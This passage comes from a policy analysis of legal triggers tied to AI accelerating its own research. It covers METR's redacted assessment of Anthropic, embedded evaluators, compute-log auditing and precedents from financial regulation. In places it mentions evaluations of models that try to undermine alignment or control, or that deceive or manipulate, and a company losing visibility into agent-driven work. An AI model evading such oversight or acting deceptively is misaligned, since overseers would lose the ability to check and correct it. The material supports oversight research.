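METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. The outside evidence existed only because Anthropic had released the model. If a company keeps a model for its own research, reviewers may have no outside evidence to check the company's account against.

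METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested that Anthropic report algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs over time, since these measures depend less on opinion.

### "Less than two" and 1.97

Anthropic said publicly in its August report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, a claim also reported in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two.

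METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was as consistent with 1.3 as with 1.97, so readers couldn't tell whether the company was close to the threshold in its own policy. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models available by July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the understatement did not change the overall safety verdict. The understatement would have mattered a great deal if a legal duty had depended on the number.

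A law could largely prevent this problem by requiring companies to publish their central estimate, their range, and the main assumptions behind them. Outsiders could learn little about how a company trains its models from a single ratio, so the case for keeping it secret is weak.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a much larger assessment that ran from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but it accepted free tokens and used most of them to analyse data.

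METR's evaluators saw Anthropic's measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and benchmark scores for internal models. METR's list of this material, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes Anthropic's analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work and its forecasts for a future model. Brinsa reports that METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. With those dates, METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as public ones.

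Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from the company's benchmark scores without running the tests itself. METR could have noticed a wrong score only if it conflicted with other records or with what staff said.

Interviewees gave different explanations for the speed-up. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The informal estimate of a 12-fold uplift came from emoji polls of employees on the company's chat system, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

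METR could publish its main conclusions, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and said it was removing details that could help other developers speed up. METR could say whether a finding depended on redacted material, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

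Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive. METR itself says readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because evidence of how a company sped up its research may also show others how to do the same, and publishing it could accelerate the whole industry. Full publication is therefore unlikely to be the right way to verify this kind of measurement.

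A second group of experts could read the unredacted assessment in confidence instead. Much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and METR's team was not unanimous, so another group might reach a different estimate. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress use its existing subpoena power to obtain the full assessment. Reading the full assessment would help establish whether METR's conclusions follow from its evidence, but not whether Anthropic had given METR everything relevant.

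### Who controls what evaluators publish

Anthropic could veto or redact METR's review of the February report, but did neither. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the same powers over this review and again made no redactions.

The terms have since improved for METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that six METR staff would have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

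A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, and the research groups Goodfire and Transluce. All four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Work | Staff and time | Subject | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's February report | Small team, about two months | Risk from automated research | Veto and redactions |
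| METR's assessment of Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | Acceleration and its causes | Redaction of any non-public information |
| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic | Six people | Risk assessments | Narrow redactions, no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Attempts by models to undermine alignment or control | Redaction of confidential information, requests for delay |
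| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Same as for Apollo Research |

Altman promised in September to give outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement did not meet Altman's promise.

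For a trigger based on research automation, what outside assessors examine may matter more than the redaction terms. OpenAI describes its programme as an evaluation of alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a study of whether OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. This work doesn't check the figures OpenAI publishes on agents' success rates or researchers' spending, so those figures may get no outside examination comparable to METR's work at Anthropic.

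Apollo Research reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it secured the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work in public. Every evaluator should have this right. Without it, readers can't tell an evaluator that searched thoroughly and found nothing from one that the developer prevented from looking.

Evaluators who work inside a company can look for problems during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such a test could also come too late to detect research acceleration, since a company can use a model for research long before releasing it.

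But these arrangements are voluntary, and the company chooses its evaluators. An evaluator that takes no money may still want to be invited back, which gives it a reason to avoid offending the company.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises the more basic objection that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and she worries that talk of auditing is therefore premature. Her objection is strongest for loss of control, which has no settled measure. It is weaker for research automation, where a regulator could define some of the figures in advance, such as the compute used to run research agents. An auditor could then check whether the company had followed the definitions, even if experts still disagreed about how dangerous the result was.

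### Evidence that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill

Developers already submit confidential filings in California and will begin doing so in New York in January. These filings could contain much of what Anthropic redacted, because a regulator can read material that a company would never show its rivals. But neither state currently requires a figure for acceleration, and each company writes its own summary.

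A regulator could compare a developer's filings with what the developer tells investors and tax authorities. A company that wants its safety regulator to think its research is progressing slowly may want investors to believe the opposite, so large differences would be worth investigating.

Regulators have only partial powers to inspect developers. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, but whether it covers unreleased models is disputed. California's SB 53 gives regulators no power to search a company's research logs or question its staff. The Great American AI Act would add licensed auditors, but it is still a draft. To check a developer's figures on how much AI accelerates its research, an inspector would need the original benchmark runs, a list of every internal model, and the right to choose which employees to interview, since volunteers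 may differ from their colleagues.

Whistleblowers can reveal omissions that an evaluator never thought to ask about. In 2025, METR had to ask Anthropic whether any employee had raised concerns relevant to its sabotage report. The company replied that it had received no reports of sabotage-related violations of its safety policy. A government channel would let employees answer that question themselves.

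SB 53 already protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations, but the people who know most about the pace of research may work on training models instead. A law with an acceleration trigger should protect them too, and explicitly cover reports that a company has misstated its figures. IFP wants Congress to include whistleblower protections in a federal transparency law.

### Checking how data centres use compute

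Monitoring how companies use their compute needs the most research. IFP proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium, which does not yet exist, would build and deploy verification technology, set up test hardware for government, companies and nonprofits, and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants prize competitions, new research programmes at two government funding agencies, and at least $84 million a year for the Center.

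Suppose a company reports that research agents use 20% of its compute. In a simple verification scheme, an inspector could first establish how many chips the company has, perhaps from sales records and electricity use. The company would keep a tamper-resistant log of every job those chips run, labelled as training, experiments, research agents or customer service. The inspector would then rerun a random sample of jobs and check that the results match the log and the jobs match their labels.

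If the company has mislabelled a fraction f of its jobs and the inspector checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false label is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 5% of the labels are false, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95% chance of finding a false one. If only 1% are false, the chance falls to about 45%, and the inspector needs about 300 checks to reach 95%. Small samples could therefore deter large-scale mislabelling. But jobs vary greatly in size, so the inspector would have to weight the sample by compute. Otherwise, a company could hide a lot of research in a few very large jobs.

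Rerunning a job also requires the company's code and models, which it will not want to hand over. The check would need a secure facility that both sides trust, which is one reason to build test hardware before writing a legal requirement. Large training runs cost too much to repeat, so inspectors would have to rerun short segments, and small numerical differences between runs can make an honestly reported result look wrong. Random checks can't find chips that the company left out of the log.

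If countries adopt a trigger together, inspectors may not be able to enter every data centre. IFP therefore recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the cooperation of the country being monitored. Outside observers might be able to tell from electricity use that a data centre is busy, but it would be much harder to tell whether its chips are running research agents or answering customers' questions.

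## How early and how reliably a trigger can fire

Checking a developer's figures takes time, and a company whose models improve faster makes more progress while everyone waits. A simple formula converts the wait into progress:

$$P = A \times D$$

The progress a company makes between crossing a threshold and the duty taking effect is P = A × D, where D is the length of that delay and A is the average pace of progress during it, as a multiple of the baseline pace. P is expressed as the time the same progress would have taken at the baseline pace. At double the baseline pace, a four-month delay allows eight months of progress, four more than the company would have made without the acceleration.

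### Where the time goes

A company can't see a speed-up in its models' scores until it has trained and tested the models. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the research that produced the models is over by then. The company also needs scores from several models, because a single high score might be a one-off jump.

Scores on Anthropic's capability index have recently risen by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's graph. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 15 points a year, and the gap between the two trends grows by a little over one point a month. If a model's score could be wrong by three points, the faster trend would have to continue for nearly three months before the gap was larger than the error, and for longer to rule out a one-time jump.

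Tests of what a model can do alone could give an earlier warning, but they stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated and that the company was less confident than before that the risk from automated research was low. Without such tests, a company has to rely more on trends, which take longer to establish.

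Analysis, review and a decision follow the measurements. Anthropic's risk report, published on August 14, covered the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The table starts from July 15 because METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by then.

| Step | Dates in 2026 | Days | Days of progress at double pace |
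|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic prepares its risk report | July 15 to August 14 | 30 | 60 |
| METR completes and publishes its assessment | August 14 to November 5 | 83 | 166 |
| Anthropic declares the threshold met | November 5 to November 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | July 15 to November 10 | 118 | 236 |

The four months between July 15 and the declaration therefore contained about eight months of progress at the old pace. If the acceleration factor was 1.3, they contained five months of progress, and if it was 3, nearly a year. The starting date is also uncertain. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold by July 15. If they were right, the delay was shorter, and there may have been none, because Anthropic based its declaration on what it expected.

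Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of the declaration. Its policy allows up to six months between risk reports, so the next could come as late as mid-February 2027, and outside reviewers then have 30 days to comment. The first outside review under the rule could therefore come as late as eight months after July 15. At double pace, those eight months would bring 16 months' worth of progress.

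The review requirement may not apply yet. It covers reports on a model over the threshold. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner argues that this can be consistent with the next day's declaration, which concerned the company's expected pace rather than one model. A law would have to specify whether its duty attaches to a model or to the company.

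Outside review took 83 of the 118 days. It was also slow earlier in the year, when METR (2026) did not publish its review of Anthropic's February report until May 8. Evaluators who already work inside a company could start sooner, and a law could impose a light duty based on the company's own figure until they finish.

Legislators can also use the formula to estimate how often companies should report. Under a fixed schedule, more progress happens between reports as the pace increases. If legislators want no more than six months' worth of progress at the baseline pace between reports, a company needs to report every six months at that pace, every three months at double the pace, and about every five weeks at five times the pace.

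### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so it has to describe its business risks to investors. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it twice in the next 15 days. Zinner compared the three versions of the paragraph on acceleration.

In October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". On November 2, it added that it had in the past failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards. It also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, mentioned the new safety text alongside the quarterly results and $895.4 billion of compute commitments.

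In *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 10, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. A law should not leave a regulator to learn from an investment document that a company has crossed the threshold, because a company that isn't selling shares would never file one.

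Anthropic's admission on November 2 that it recognised an acceleration only in retrospect is the strongest evidence that a trigger based on observed progress will be late. Anthropic probably meant the speed-up of late 2025. It had all its own measurements, so an outsider with less data would probably have noticed no sooner. This delay comes before the 118 days in the table.

Public estimates also lagged private ones. In August, Anthropic's private central estimate was already just under two. The public figure in the safety document for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, was "at least" 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. It then rose to 1.7 and 1.9. These estimates used different methods and different models, so they don't show how the true pace grew. But a rule based on published figures would probably have fired later than one based on the company's internal estimate.

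Companies can also miss things that are much easier to check than a trend. Anthropic disclosed in August that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats for eleven months. If a legal trigger depends on a company's own monitoring, someone needs to test regularly that the monitoring works.

### Whether OpenAI's fivefold level comes too late

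Critics of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* argue that its Critical level for self-improvement would fire only after about three years' worth of progress. They assume that the pace jumps from one to five times that of 2024 and that "several months" means six. Five times six months is 30 months, so their assumptions give two and a half years. If "several" means three, the total is 15 months.

A sudden jump is a generous assumption, though. Suppose the pace climbs steadily from one to five over a year, averaging three. The company then makes three years of progress before the six-month period begins and two and a half more during it, for a total of five and a half years in 18 months. The company would cross a twofold threshold three months into the climb if the pace were not required to last.

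Analysis and review would add to this delay. If they took 118 days, as they did at Anthropic, the company, working at five times its old pace, would meanwhile make as much further progress as it used to make in 19 months. The critics are therefore right that the lagging indicator is late, and their estimate may be too low.

An advantage of a very high threshold is that measurement error is unlikely to trigger it. The highest estimate in METR's range for Anthropic is 2.9.

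The critics would instead halt development when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months of human work. If the horizon is one working week in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach two months about 11 months later. This rule doesn't require a baseline for the pace of research or months of sustained acceleration. However, a test score is weak grounds for a halt, and testers would need many tasks that take people months.

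### How the standard of evidence changes the verdict

We can turn METR's estimate for Anthropic into probabilities by assuming an 80% chance that the true factor is between 1.3 and 3, and a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) centred on 2.

The table uses three standards of evidence. "More likely than not" is the usual standard in American civil cases and means a probability above 50%. "Clear and convincing" is a stricter standard that courts use for serious matters such as ending a parent's rights over a child. Courts don't give it a number, so the 75% used in the table is an assumption. "Plausible" in the table means a probability of at least 10%.

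| Threshold for the acceleration factor | Chance that Anthropic had crossed it | Plausible | More likely than not | Clear and convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 81% | Met | Met | Met |
| 2 | 50% | Met | Borderline | Not met |
| 2.4 | 29% | Met | Not met | Not met |
| 5 | Under 1% | Not met | Not met | Not met |

By METR's figures, the 2.4 row represents double the pace Anthropic would have had without AI. The result for a doubling is borderline and depends on which evidence a court accepts. If the court relies only on the index, which has a central estimate of 1.9 and an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the pace had doubled is only about 40%.

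Changing the standard of proof has much the same effect as moving the threshold. With this much uncertainty, a rule that requires a plausible doubling fires once the central estimate reaches about 1.3, while one that requires clear and convincing evidence of a doubling fires only at about 2.5. If the pace rose by 0.1 each month, the two rules would fire about a year apart, and the company would make nearly two years of progress in between. If METR could halve its uncertainty, they would fire at about 1.6 and 2.2, or six months apart. Better measurement would therefore reduce the delay that comes with requiring stronger evidence.

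For now, a company's lawyers could easily dispute a finding. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. A court therefore couldn't reject the lower estimates for poor fit. If the law required clear and convincing evidence, the company would probably win any case near the threshold.

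### The costs of false and missed alarms

Which standard is best depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let F be the cost of imposing the duty when it isn't needed, and M the harm from failing to impose it when it is. If p is the probability that the company has crossed the threshold, imposing the duty has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a missed alarm does nine times as much harm as a false one, the duty should apply at a probability of 10%. If they do equal harm, it should apply at 50%, and if a false alarm does three times as much harm, at 75%. Imposing a light duty by mistake does little harm, but a light duty also prevents less harm, so its lightness alone does not justify applying it at a low probability. A duty to report, for example, is worth imposing early only if someone will use the reports.

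A false alarm that triggered a duty to slow down would delay useful products and research and could give rivals the lead. It could also make people less willing to believe the next alarm, which might be real.

Anthropic's acceleration could be a false alarm for a rule meant to detect AI speeding up its own development. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist discusses METR's finding that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same factor in late 2025, so each company has had one such speed-up. Nobody had credited AI coding agents with the first, because they were not yet good enough. Nostalgebraist asks why the second could not simply be the result of large-scale training of reasoning models,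 which came later at Anthropic.

This is a good explanation of how the speed-up began. In its August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up. But it also believed that its models had been key to sustaining the faster trend, and METR reached a similar view. More data would show whether the acceleration levels off or keeps growing, but at double pace, another year's worth of progress would happen during a six-month wait.

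How much a missed alarm matters depends mostly on whether the acceleration continues to grow. A year of inaction brings two years of progress if the pace stays at double, but three if it climbs steadily from double to quadruple over the year. Cotra calculates that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR examined. Limited experiment compute could still slow things down, though the extrapolation assumes it won't.

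A company may also become harder to supervise during the delay. Anthropic warned investors that as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes". A government can lift a mistaken duty after a few months, though it can't give back the lost time. It would be harder to restore human understanding of research that agents had already done, or to undo what a new model had made possible. This difference favours a low standard of evidence for duties that keep research visible and are easy to reverse. The case for a low standard is weaker for a long slowdown that binds only one company, because that company could permanently lose its lead over a false alarm.

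### Forecasts and observations

A trigger that accepts forecasts, as Anthropic's does, can fire before the acceleration happens. If Anthropic's policy had required an observed doubling, the company might still have been analysing its data in December.

But forecasts give early warning only when forecasters see the change coming. Greenblatt's forecast for the year was well below a factor of two, and Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration either. A doubling threshold based on such forecasts would not have fired in January, but the measurements available by November made it at least a close call. A law should therefore accept either forecasts or measurements, as Anthropic's policy does.

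Forecasts are also harder to review in court than observed progress. An inspector can compare an observed rate of progress with benchmark runs and training records. A forecast can't yet be checked against such records, so a judge can examine only whether the data, method and reasoning were sensible at the time. American courts generally give government agencies some latitude on technical predictions, which would help a regulator defend a careful forecast. A company could still argue that an equally careful forecast reached the opposite conclusion.

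Anthropic's declaration would be difficult for outsiders to review. The filing does not specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Nobody had to prove that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, because the company declared it. A regulator making the same finding against a company's wishes would first need access to the forecasts, and would then need to give its reasons.

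A law could make forecasts easier to check by requiring each company to file one confidentially every quarter, with a central estimate, a range and a date. For instance, a company might forecast that its pace over the next six months would be 2.2 times the baseline, with an 80% chance of falling between 1.6 and 3. A regulator could compare the forecast with the result six months later and, over several years, learn whether that company's forecasts tended to be too low. A finding based on a forecast could expire after a year unless measurements had confirmed it. This would limit the burden of a false alarm, but the expiry date would have to allow for the months that measurement takes, or the duty could lapse before the evidence arrived.

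## Designation in banking and public health as precedents

Regulators of finance and public health already act on uncertain warnings by designating firms or declaring emergencies. In the United States, a council of regulators can designate financial firms other than banks if their failure could damage the economy, but no such firm has held that designation since 2018. International regulators use a formula to identify the most important global banks every year, but the extra capital these banks must hold is based on data from two years earlier. The World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency within days, but it took more than four months to do so for Ebola in 2014 and one month for COVID-19.

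### How the United States designates non-bank firms

The collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the near-collapse of the insurer AIG deepened the financial crisis of 2008. The federal government had regulated neither firm as strictly as a commercial bank. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). Section 113 of the Act lets FSOC place a non-bank financial firm under Federal Reserve supervision and stricter safety rules if the firm's financial distress, or the nature and scale of its business, could threaten the country's financial stability.

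FSOC has to weigh eleven factors, which the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) lists. They include how much a firm has borrowed, its ties to other large firms and its reliance on short-term funding. The last factor is any other risk that FSOC considers relevant. None of them comes with a number, so in 2012 FSOC added a numerical screen. A firm went on to closer review if it had at least $50 billion in assets and also reached any one of these levels:

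| Measure | Level |
|---|---|
| Credit default swaps on the firm (contracts that pay out if it defaults) | $30 billion |
| Liabilities from derivatives | $3.5 billion |
| Outstanding debt | $20 billion |
| Assets relative to equity | 15 to 1 |
| Debt due within a year, relative to assets | 10% |

A firm with $60 billion in assets and $25 billion in debt would go on to closer review, but one with $45 billion in assets normally would not, however much it had borrowed. FSOC did not designate firms on the basis of this screen alone. It next consulted the firm's existing regulators and made a fuller evaluation before asking the firm itself for information.

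The U.S. Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011) requires two thirds of the voting members, including the chair, to vote for a designation. That is seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled. As chair, the Treasury Secretary can block any designation alone.

FSOC must first notify the firm, which has 30 days to ask for a hearing. FSOC must hold the hearing within another 30 days and decide within 60 days after that. These steps can take 120 days. In an emergency, FSOC can act first and hear the firm afterwards. Under the U.S. Code, it must then issue a final decision within 30 days of the hearing.

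A designated firm has 30 days to sue. The court can overturn the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", which means roughly that FSOC failed to reason properly from its evidence or to follow its own rules. FSOC must also review each designation at least once a year and can lift it by another two-thirds vote.

### The four designated firms

FSOC has used this power on four firms. It made the first designations 15 months after finishing its rules and nearly three years after Congress passed the Act.

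| Firm | Designated | Designation ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Capital (lender) | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC vote, after the firm shrank |
| AIG (insurer) | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC vote |
| Prudential Financial (insurer) | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC vote |
| MetLife (insurer) | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

GE Capital, the lending arm of the manufacturer General Electric, escaped designation by becoming a much smaller and safer company. It disposed of $272 billion in assets, more than five times the size at which FSOC began to consider a firm for designation. It also cut its use of short-term funding by 86% and reorganised its corporate structure. Designation was not the only motive, since General Electric wanted to concentrate on manufacturing anyway. But the annual review should encourage firms to reduce their risks in this way to escape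 stricter rules.

An AI company would find this route harder because it can't sell off what it has learned about automating research, the way GE Capital could sell the loans that made it a threat. It could still reduce the danger, for example by improving how it monitors its agents, but it would be released from designation only if the rule counted that as grounds.

Prudential's release is harder to explain. Its total assets grew while it was designated, yet FSOC concluded that it was no longer a threat. The Congressional Research Service judges that much of the evidence in FSOC's 66-page explanation either contradicted this conclusion or was heavily redacted. The presidency and most of FSOC's membership had also changed since the designation, so outsiders could not tell whether the decision reflected a change in the firm or only the change in FSOC's members.

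For the three insurers, designation also brought fewer obligations than Congress had intended. The Federal Reserve struggled to adapt rules written for banks to insurance. It proposed stricter standards for insurers but never finalized them. A legislator who wrote a trigger for AI research but left regulators to define the duty later would risk the same outcome, with much less time available.

### Why MetLife won in court

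MetLife sued in January 2015, and Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ruled in its favour in March 2016. She accepted that MetLife was the kind of firm FSOC could designate. But according to a summary by the law firm Simpson Thacher (2016), she found that FSOC had departed from its own published standards. It had assumed that MetLife would fail without assessing how likely that was, and had reasoned about the consequences without quantifying them.

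The judge also faulted FSOC for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife. According to the law firm Dechert's commentary, *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC*, she reasoned that an agency that doesn't know the costs can't know whether designation does much more harm than good, so it can't show that its choice is reasonable.

FSOC's approach was easier to defend than its loss in court suggests. Section 113 concerns the harm that a firm's distress could cause, and few people foresaw which firms would fail in 2008. A council that had to show failure was likely might never act in time. FSOC ran into difficulty because it had promised a fuller assessment in its guidance and did not carry one out. The government appealed, but the first Trump administration dropped the appeal in 2018, so no higher court ruled on the dispute.

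A regulator of AI research could lose in the same way. Suppose it promised in its guidance to estimate the probability that a company's pace had doubled, but then designated a company by describing how dangerous a doubling would be. METR's figures for Anthropic would help it estimate the probability, but it would have to explain why it relied on the estimate of about two rather than the 1.4 that includes other developers. Congress could prevent much of this litigation by specifying in the statute which estimate counts and whether the regulator must weigh the company's costs.

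### How the standard changed with each administration

FSOC has rewritten its guidance under each of the last three presidencies, although section 113 has stayed the same. In 2019, under President Trump, it said it would first try to regulate a risky activity across all firms, and would designate a single firm only if that failed. It would also compare the costs and benefits of designation, estimate how likely the firm was to get into distress, and tell a designated firm what it had to do to have the designation removed.

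Under President Biden, FSOC removed the first three of these hurdles in guidance in the Federal Register (2023). The second Trump administration then proposed to restore them in the Federal Register (2026). The proposal would also raise the level of harm that counts as a threat. Since 2023, events have had to be capable only of "substantially impair[ing]" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The proposal would again require, as the 2019 guidance did, the prospect of "severe damage" to the broader economy.

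The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) points out that FSOC would now consider impediments to economic growth when it looks for risks to financial stability. Burdensome regulation could therefore count as a risk itself. FSOC was still working on a final version in mid-July, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026).

The 2026 proposal would also add a step before designation, in which FSOC would tell a firm or its regulators how to deal with the risk and generally expect them to do so within 180 days. If the formal procedure followed and took its full 120 days, the two would take 300 days in total. An AI company working at double pace would make about 20 months of progress in that time.

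FSOC acknowledges in the proposal that its preference for other measures and the cost-benefit test may delay a response to a threat that designation would handle better. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), which two other advocacy groups joined, objects that the changes will make it harder to designate risky firms. FSOC replies that rules on an activity treat similar firms alike, while designating one firm can push business to its competitors. This is a good argument for AI too, since a rule on when agents may launch training runs, for instance, would bind every frontier company at once and leave none at a disadvantage. But FSOC can only recommend rules on activities to other regulators, and the Congressional Research Service finds that those regulators have adopted almost none since 2019.

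The power to designate has gone unused. The *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of federal inspectors general (CIGFO), found that FSOC's committee on designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that nobody had selected a company for designation, and that two other committees had met regularly to watch for threats. The auditors accepted this and suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company was under in-depth review.

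That may be sensible for a committee that has no work, but it also removes the occasion when members would have to ask whether they had missed a company. A law on AI research could require a written decision about each frontier company every six months, with reasons for any decision not to act. Congress would then at least have a record of inaction to examine.

The Congressional Research Service offers three possible reasons why the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has designated no firms since 2014: no remaining firm could threaten financial stability, the council's members don't believe designation helps, or designation has become politically impossible. It finds several signs of the third. FSOC had designated only four firms, so each could complain that the government had singled it out while leaving its competitors alone. FSOC also moved too slowly to designate enough others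 to answer that complaint.

FSOC's designation of payment and clearing systems has been much less controversial. It designated eight in 2012, and all eight are still on the list. They kept their existing regulators, their new duties resembled the old ones, and they gained access to accounts and emergency lending at the Federal Reserve. An AI regulator could avoid some complaints about unfairness by covering all the frontier companies from the start, which is feasible because there are so few. Building on existing duties would be harder, since American regulators impose hardly any on AI research.

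### The formula for global banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which central banks and bank regulators from around the world agree on common standards, uses a formula instead. It compares each large bank with a sample that includes the world's 75 largest. For each of 13 measures, it divides the bank's figure by the total for the sample. It combines these shares into five categories and averages the categories:

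$$S = 10{,}000 \times \frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3 + s_4 + s_5}{5}$$

Here S is the bank's score and each s is the bank's share of the sample total in one category. An invented bank might have these shares:

| Category | What it covers | Bank's share |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Loans, securities and other exposures | 3.0% |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | 2.5% |
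| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of assets, underwriting and trading | 2.0% |
| Complexity | Derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for sale | 3.0% |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 2.5% |

The shares add up to 13%, so their average is 2.6% and the score is 260. A bank with a score of at least 130 counts as a global systemically important bank and must hold extra capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses). The requirement is 1% of risk-weighted assets for scores of 130 to 229 and 1.5% for 230 to 329, rising in steps to 3.5% at the top of the current scale. If the invented bank has €800 billion in risk-weighted assets, it needs an extra €12 billion. Supervisors can override a score only in exceptional cases.

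This kind of score avoids the dispute that FSOC lost, because the formula measures how much damage a bank's failure would do and does not require anyone to estimate how likely that failure is. The rules also set the duty in advance, so no official has to decide whether to impose it.

However, the process takes about two years. The November 2025 list used banks' figures from the end of 2024, and the resulting capital requirements apply from January 1, 2027. A bank whose score falls can usually reduce its capital sooner. The two-year delay is tolerable because a bank's place in the financial system seldom changes quickly, though banks can lower their scores at year-end. An AI company whose pace of progress had doubled would make four years' worth of progress at its earlier pace in that time.

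The formula also can't detect a change that affects every bank equally. If all the banks in the sample doubled in size, each would keep the same share and the same score. A similar score for AI companies, based on their shares of research compute or of agents' working time, would identify the leaders but would not change if they all automated their research at the same pace. It could help decide which companies a law covers, but to detect acceleration, a regulator would still need to compare each company with its own past or with a fixed baseline.

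### How the World Health Organization declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, apply to events instead of firms. They begin with a test for notification. A government must ask four questions about an unusual outbreak or other health event:

- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
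- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

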